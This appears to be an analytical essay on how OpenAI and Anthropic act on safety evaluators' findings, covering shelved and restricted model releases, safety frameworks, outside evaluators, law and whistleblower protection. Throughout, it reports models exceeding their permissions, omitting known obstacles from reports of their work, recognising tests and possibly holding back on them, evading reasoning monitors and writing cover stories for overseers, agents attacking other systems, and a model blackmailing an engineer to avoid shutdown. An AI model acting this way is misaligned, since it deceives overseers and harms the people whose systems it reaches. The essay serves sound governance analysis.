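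The decision is well documented. The Journal first reported it, OpenAI confirmed it on the record, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credits the New York Times with a similar account. Nobody outside the company has been able to check how badly the model performed. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

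### What the decision cost

OpenAI has not published an estimate of the cost. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited 47 days for a better Astra model if GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out on 1 October, or 17 days if it would have come out on 31 October. The longer delay is about as long as a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

However, OpenAI had other new models to sell in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI soon launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Digital Trends, Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a coding test at roughly a fifth of the cost. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, the date of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Waiting therefore cost OpenAI only the extra revenue that GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned on top of these models, and that revenue may have been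 fairly small.

Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could also have been expensive. An agent that ignores its permissions is most likely to harm the customer who gave it access to files and accounts, and that customer can cancel a contract or sue. In the earlier delay calculation, much of the harm would count as L, which falls on the lab, and less as E, which falls on outsiders. Many users, by contrast, enjoy flattery and keep coming back. A lab that cared only about profit might therefore have held back GPT-6.1 Astra while launching the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

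This makes the decision weaker evidence that OpenAI will sacrifice profit for safety, although it is still good evidence that a test result can stop a launch. OpenAI also gave up something its customers wanted. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at continuing to work when it met an obstacle, which makes a model worth more to a business.

### Where OpenAI set the bar

Other releases from the same weeks give some idea of what OpenAI was willing to accept. Digital Trends reported these results from OpenAI's tests:

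| Model | Failed a computer-use safety stress test | Tried to get round a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

The article calls the last model only "Astra", and its scores seem to be those of GPT-6 Astra, the released model that the article uses for its other comparisons. The article links these scores to the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but they probably don't measure that model's performance.

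GPT-6 Sol tried to get round a warning in nearly two-thirds of these tests, yet OpenAI released it about a week before shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which failed both tests more often than Astra. It may have tolerated more misbehaviour from Sol because a weaker model can do less damage. It may also compare each model mainly with the one it replaces. GPT-6.1 Sol behaved much better than GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within limits set by users.

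A rule that a new model must be no worse than its predecessor is easy to apply, and it would have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But if the old model misbehaves often, a new one can misbehave just as often and still pass.

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, however, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which cites the news agency AFP.

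Both may be right, because a model can improve on one set of tests and get worse on another. The institute had also tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment for OpenAI's system card, so OpenAI may have seen similar results before the launch. If it did, it judged them acceptable or trusted its own tests more. OpenAI shelved its next model for similar faults 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

### The replacement

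GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale seven weeks after OpenAI cancelled its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the new model is the company's most capable for complex professional work and follows users' directions more closely when it writes documents. It is unclear whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or trained the new model separately.

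It is also unclear how far OpenAI fixed the faults. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This closely resembles one of the two reasons Jain gave for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

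GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, which could then have met the same release standard despite this flaw. OpenAI may also have lowered the standard, or decided that better performance elsewhere made up for the omissions. The card compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so publishing the scores of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would largely settle the question.

The timing gives some reason to suspect commercial pressure. The launch came days before Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, went public, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI also told reporters that the model beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. But OpenAI had just spent seven weeks without its planned flagship and would have wanted to launch a replacement anyway, and no one has reported that an evaluator asked for more time.

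OpenAI's tests may also be getting worse at revealing the kind of problem that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI's own high-level biological tests showed a slight decline, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model sensed it was being tested on biology and in effect held back, whether or not it chose to. Sequitur may also just have asked different questions. But if models learn to behave well only when they recognise a test, a lab could follow its rules honestly and still find fewer reasons to stop a launch.

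### The holds of August 2026

OpenAI had already paused some model development for two weeks that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Concern about GPT-6 Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks had also delayed that model's release, according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages starting on 3 September, first to selected customers and then to people on the more expensive plans. Users of the free and cheapest plans got no access. Gulf News quoted Greg Brockman, the company's president, as saying, "At this level of capability, safety has to become our top priority." OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

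Restricting a release costs a lab much less than cancelling it. Most businesses want help with code and documents and would never notice that the model refuses to attack a network, so the lab keeps most of the revenue while preventing much of the possible harm. Restricting the free plan may even save money, since those users pay nothing and large models are expensive to run. These measures may have been sensible, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety were costly.

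OpenAI gave up more in the two-week pause, which slowed work on models it was still developing. But it began the pause after a public disaster had damaged another company. Managers who dismiss an employee's prediction may still act after it comes true.

OpenAI also paused training in the autumn after further incidents involving internet access. Shortly before launching GPT-6.2 Astra, it resumed training its most capable models with their internet access cut off, Bloomberg reported. That restriction addresses the problem much more directly than waiting a fixed number of weeks would have.

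### Models the labs have not released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release these models, which were much stronger than any the companies had released. Researchers had found the models difficult or even impossible to control in some tests, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

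The sources described a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop. Employees and researchers who knew what a release could lead to said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

This fear was about a decision the executives had not yet made. The sources are anonymous, some who described the debate worked outside the two companies, and Mills does not say how many of them raised profit. None of them described a launch that executives had approved over their objections. The models were still unreleased, which suggests the companies had held them back out of caution, although a lab may also hold back a model because it is unfinished or too expensive to run.

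Some leaders had voiced similar concerns in public. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. These statements count against several employees' complaint to Mills that executives had lost touch with the risks. But supporting limits that would also bind competitors is easier than holding back a model alone.

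OpenAI told Mills that it had new safety requirements that might slow its model releases. Anthropic replied that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and noted that it had delayed pre-training, the first major stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. That delay is the only specific sacrifice in either reply. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* observed that Axios reported no response from executives to the claim about profit.

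Anthropic also argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since OpenAI never intended to sell the prototype that was mainly responsible. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep their strongest models internal but let outsiders use them through products for businesses or scientists. A lab could then earn a great deal from a model it had officially judged too dangerous to release.

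Politicians responded quickly to the Axios report. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act. On the same day, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price, according to Yahoo Finance, as cited by IBTimes UK. The fall may have been unrelated to the Axios report, but a public company will find it harder to hold back its best model if each delay lowers its share price.

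### How these cases differ from the overrides

A lab may be more likely to act on a finding if it is a test score rather than a tester's impression, if a written rule applies, or if it comes after a public incident. The lab may also find it easier to wait if its rivals are slowing down.

| Case | Type of finding | Recent public incident | Written rule | Were rivals slowing? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
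| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' impressions | None known | None that required a stop | No | Launched |
| Monitoring complaints, 2026 | Employees' judgment | The attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened | None reported | No sign of it | Tests went ahead |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Concern about measured cyber ability | Attack on Hugging Face | Safety framework covered cyber ability | Little sign of it | Delayed, then restricted |
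| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failures in internal tests | Agents' visits to US government websites | A "bar" that OpenAI did not publish | Leaders had called for it | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Measured tendency to omit obstacles | Several earlier that year | Unclear | Both main labs were still releasing models | Launched |

In these cases, OpenAI set aside people's impressions and acted on measurements until November. A measured fault does not always stop a launch either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with one, though it may reasonably have thought the fault was minor. Still, a number makes a warning harder to dismiss as vague and lets a manager compare two models.

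OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra in August, before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in September, so such a call does not seem to have been necessary for delaying a release. It may have made it easier to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because Altman had endorsed the call and releasing a model with known faults two weeks later would have looked hypocritical. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing. By November, thezvi was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to the model Anthropic had released in June.

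Public incidents fit the pattern better. OpenAI's delays came after the attack on Hugging Face, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days after disclosing that its models had accessed the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Launching a model that exceeded its permissions would have been unusually risky for the company's reputation that week.

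Testers' findings can also change a release without a public incident. In 2023, findings about chemical weapons led OpenAI to change GPT-4 before its release, even though ChatGPT's success had given the company a strong reason to hurry. The testers had six months, so OpenAI could fix the problem without canceling anything.

Five cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially since all five come from one company. OpenAI's models became more dangerous between April 2025 and September 2026, and its staff presumably learned from their mistakes. OpenAI may have acted on the later findings simply because they were more serious.

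### Why counting cases gives no rate

A careful lab and a reckless one could have the same number of known cases. Suppose evaluators at one lab raise 100 serious objections, and managers heed 80 and override 20. If the public hears about 2.5% of the heeded objections and 10% of the overrides, it will know of two cases of each kind.

Suppose another lab heeds only 20 objections and overrides 80, and the public hears about 10% of the heeded ones and 2.5% of the overrides. The public will again know of two cases of each kind, so the two labs' public records will look identical, even though the first lab heeds four times as many objections as it overrides and the second does the reverse.

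A delay can stay secret as easily as a dismissed warning that turned out not to matter. If a lab has not announced a launch date, nobody outside will notice when it postpones the launch by three weeks to fix a fault. The two formal requests for delay by OpenAI's safety and security committee are on record through Zico Kolter's trial testimony, not through an announcement at the time.

The share of cases that become public also changes over time. After the attack on Hugging Face, reporters had more reason to ask about safety, employees to talk, and labs to publicise their caution. A rise in reported delays during 2026 could therefore mean that labs had become more careful, or only that outsiders were hearing about more of their decisions. For example, the Wall Street Journal was the first to report the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI might otherwise have kept to itself.

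Calculating a rate would require a list of every serious objection, written down before the outcome was known, and what managers did about each one. The list would have to include false alarms and warnings that turned out not to matter. Barez, who leads the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford's Martin School, welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI had made it.

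## What labs' safety rules promise, and who can enforce them

OpenAI has not published the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic do each publish a *safety framework*, a set of rules on which test results require which safeguards and who decides. These frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks. A model can satisfy every rule in them and still flatter its users or get the dose of a common drug wrong, so they cover very little of what raters and expert testers notice.

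### What stops a release, and who decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A rule about deployment alone would miss models like the prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI never intended to sell. But the development rule applies only to models that OpenAI itself judges to have reached Critical.

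The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how certain executives must be that the safeguards work. One executive might want to be 99% sure and another might settle for 80%, and both could claim to have followed the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

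Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they already are. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry. A developer should make a strong argument that neither the model's users nor anyone who steals it will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for this kind of model but does not guarantee it.

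| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (8 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which findings block a release? | A High ability, until safeguards are sufficient; a Critical ability also requires safeguards during development | Weapons abilities require continued safeguards; Anthropic promises delays only for "highly capable" models, in two situations that depend on its rivals |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust |
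| Can outside evaluators veto it? | No, they supply evidence | No, they comment |
| What allows an exception? | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The loss of a significant lead ends one of the promised delays |

Under Anthropic's procedure, an outside reviewer can do little to stop a launch. Company experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. External reviewers receive the report within a week of that and have 30 days to comment.

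So a reviewer's objection may arrive more than five weeks after the executives decide. The report also covers models that customers are already using. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the full external review does not cover it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

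External review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The trust can also ask for a review, and since April 2026 the choice of reviewer has needed its approval. These powers only let the trust get a second opinion.

An outside review can still embarrass a company into changing something. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises one exchange as METR questioning the methods of a risk report while affirming that the risk was low. The review did not block anything, but people who read it know more than those who read only Anthropic's report.

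If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with competitors, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a company in a hurry will be tempted to argue that its rivals are worse.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework has an exception based on the same argument. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

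Under this clause, another company's launch can weaken the safeguards required for a model at High, even if an evaluator has shown that the model reached that level and everyone at OpenAI agrees.

The case for the clause is that strict safeguards do little good if another model already has the same dangerous ability. Attackers will use that model, while OpenAI's honest customers put up with refusals and delays. Announcing a change is also better than relaxing the rules quietly.

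But the third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% when every lab has good safeguards, and that a rival's careless release raises it to 4%. If OpenAI then relaxes its own safeguards, the chance rises to 4.5%. OpenAI could reasonably call half a percentage point a small increase. But if the rival later repairs its model, attackers can switch to OpenAI's, so the risk will not return to 1% and may stay close to 4%. The four conditions do not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards once the rival improves.

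OpenAI judges three of the conditions itself, and outsiders can directly observe only the public acknowledgement. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. If OpenAI uses the clause, the acknowledgement will be unusually good evidence of competitive pressure, because the company will have to name another developer's release as its reason.

The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. Fortune noted that studies had found chatbots highly persuasive, although this ability is not necessarily dangerous in itself. OpenAI began rolling out HH about a week after the revision. A tester worried about the model's influence over its users had no threshold in the framework to cite.

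### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the rule as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures.

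The company removed the pledge in February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its explanation to Business Insider, as reported by Firstpost, was blunter and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

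In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

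This argument may be correct, because a pause could increase total risk if Anthropic's customers moved to a lab with worse safeguards. But every lab can make the same argument, and each may sincerely believe that it is the responsible one. The conclusion also protects Anthropic's revenue, so the company's concern for safety is hard to separate from its commercial interest.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now think no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competition, which thezvi considers oversimplified but not wrong. Another objection is that Anthropic could have made its pledge conditional on its rivals' behaviour from the start. Employees, customers and politicians who trusted the company before 2026 had good reason to read the promise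 as unconditional.

Anthropic is not known to have overridden any evaluator's finding when it removed the pledge. But the removal is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety rule, because the company itself cited competition as a reason.

Anthropic still promises to delay developing and deploying highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It may stop waiting when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will wait until it at least matches them.

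Suppose three labs are close together and one is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise does not apply. The second does not apply either, because the careless lab has no good safety argument. Yet this is when a delay would probably lose the most customers. Anthropic's promises follow much the same pattern as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Leads on Epoch AI's index are usually short, so a clear lead may be rare.

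The threshold for a highly capable model is also very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Twice that pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain.

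In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second test depends only on the overall pace of progress. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to its old speed, the company would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. Even if this forecast is right, Anthropic could by then depend heavily on automated researchers without having promised any delay.

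Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that it could not. An evaluator's warning might persuade him, but no rule in the present policy would require Anthropic to pause because of it.

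### Rules and what the labs did

Labs write their own frameworks and can revise them before a rule becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes were improvements, such as giving the trust the power to request a review.

Others removed promises. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define ASL-4, its fourth level of safeguards, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, after tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not met the earlier promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that its current policy contained ability thresholds for ASL-4. But the current policy did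 not include the detailed warning-sign tests that the company had originally promised.

Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release, so it no longer applied at launch. Anthropic explained in its changelog that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, so preparing for them one level at a time made the policy needlessly complex.

Anthropic also changed another rule in the month of the release. From 14 May, its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. This is plausible, but because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether it had reassessed the risk or wanted a standard that was easier to meet.

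Anthropic has also admitted breaches that outsiders would probably never have noticed. In October 2024, it reported on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The longer interval also meant that a model could change for longer before being tested again.

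Outsiders can check system cards more easily, because anyone can see whether a lab has published one. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* gives two examples from spring 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a "frontier" model. Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

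Neither example shows that the company skipped a test or ignored a result. Google may have finished its tests on time and been slow to write them up. But customers had already begun using Gemini 2.5 Pro when the card appeared, so they had to choose the model without seeing the card's findings. If a lab can decide that a model is not "frontier", it can also decide whether the public sees a safety report.

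Labs have a commercial reason to publish less. Anthropic's 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model often chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The headlines made the model sound dangerous, and some people on social media said they trusted Anthropic less. A rival that had found the same behaviour and kept quiet would have avoided the bad publicity, even if its model was worse.

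Anthropic's safety roadmap relies more on self-assessment. The company sets public goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and grades its own progress. In October 2026, for example, it recorded that its automated search for ways around its biological weapons safeguards had met a target due in January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had compared the system with reward programmes for outsiders that ran from April to September. This concrete test is more convincing than a general claim of progress, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result.

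Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more open about uncertainty. It has sections on the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that they recognise tests more often than it expects. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Claude may well find mistakes in the argument, but it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer on whether Anthropic's models are hiding something.

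The policy also requires an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main steps. The reviewer does not judge whether the decisions were right. Anthropic would pass if its chief executive read an evaluator's warning, rejected it for a bad reason and signed the correct form.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An evaluator working inside a company may see a warning, such as the testers' notes on the GPT-4o update, before anyone averages or summarises it.

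Anthropic committed to this kind of access in September 2026. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who could watch models in training, speak to staff and verify that the company was keeping its commitments. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. No standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

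Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason not to alarm them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access to the company and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

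Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what was removed. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has less freedom because it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, so Anthropic could in principle stop SecureBio from publishing an unwelcome conclusion.

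Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The fear is reasonable, since information about how a lab trained a model can be valuable to a competitor. The same information can also be necessary for judging the model's risks, and in these cases competition restricts what the public learns even if nobody wants to hide a danger.

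thezvi concludes that the labs are doing something useful but have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, and Apollo's complaint about OpenAI points the same way. The labs also choose their evaluators, which gives an evaluator who wants to be invited back a reason to be tactful.

None of these evaluators can stop a launch. An evaluator who sees a manager overrule a safety team can report it, perhaps months later, and a manager who expects such a report may be more careful. The effect will depend on how quickly the evaluators can publish and whether anyone with power over the company reads their reports.

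### What the law adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks the pledge faces criticism but no legal penalty.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest frontier AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a lab's published framework requires a finding to block a launch, a manager who overrules that finding could therefore put the company in breach of the law.

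However, a lab can choose which promises to put in that document. Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks and calls its main policy voluntary. According to thezvi, policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Breaking a promise in the main policy would not automatically breach SB 53.

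Amodei replied to Calvin by listing decisions that he said showed Anthropic's commitment to safety, including its support for SB 53 and its delay of the Mythos model. thezvi accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices in taking these decisions. They are evidence about the company's character, but they create no obligation that a court could enforce.

The size of the penalty matters too. In the invented example of the four-week delay, the lab decides to wait once the chance of a serious flaw reaches 20%. A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would lower that threshold only to 19.9%. The publicity of a prosecution would probably have more effect than the fine.

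The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, three times the $200 million cost of the delay in the example. The Commission would still have to discover the violation and be willing to act against a large American company.

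Amodei has proposed that American legislation go further. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. thezvi reports that he would also let states set stricter rules in most areas. Calvin says an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law.

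thezvi supports all three of the principles on assessment, auditing and evaluators, but doubts that they would have any teeth. A company that wanted to meet a reporting requirement without revealing much could probably do so. A law would have more effect on release decisions if it gave someone outside the company the power to say that a report was inadequate and to hold up the launch until the company had improved it.

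| Outside check | Does it bind? | Start | Which lost findings could it help with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Anthropic | By agreement with Anthropic | October 2026 | Averaged, outweighed or overruled findings, if METR sees the original evidence and reports it |
| White House accord | No | September 2026 | Overruled findings, if auditors learn of them |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | January 2026 | Overruled findings that the published framework makes launch-blocking |
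| EU AI Act | Yes | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Findings about serious risks that a company outweighed or overruled |

### Protection for people who speak up

If OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang has made staff afraid to talk, embedded evaluators will learn less too. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Balesni as writing that the company had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The dispute may therefore be about what counted as sensitive, which the company decides.

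OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, KJZZ reported. OpenAI did not cut off METR, which was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with it in November.

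SB 53 would probably not have helped the three in this dispute. It protects employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to act. It does not protect what they tell an outside evaluator such as METR, even if the company asked them to talk to it. Lawmakers could close this gap by protecting what employees tell evaluators the company has invited in.

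Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its policy, and staff can report anonymously to more than one person. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. But the reporting procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so it doesn't cover an employee's concern about a launch they believe is dangerous but allowed by the policy.

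Contract raters have even less protection. Anthropic's reporting procedure is for its own staff, and the special protection in SB 53 covers the developer's employees, not a contractor's workers. European whistleblower law can also protect people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so a rater in Ireland who reported a breach of the AI Act might qualify. But giving someone five minutes to check a medical answer is not in itself a breach. Raters may have to rely on labour law instead, as Stackhouse and his colleagues did.

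The frameworks do not require labs to disclose how long raters had for each task, how often they could not skip a question they did not understand, or how many disagreed. Embedded evaluators could ask for these figures, but the published terms do not require them to.
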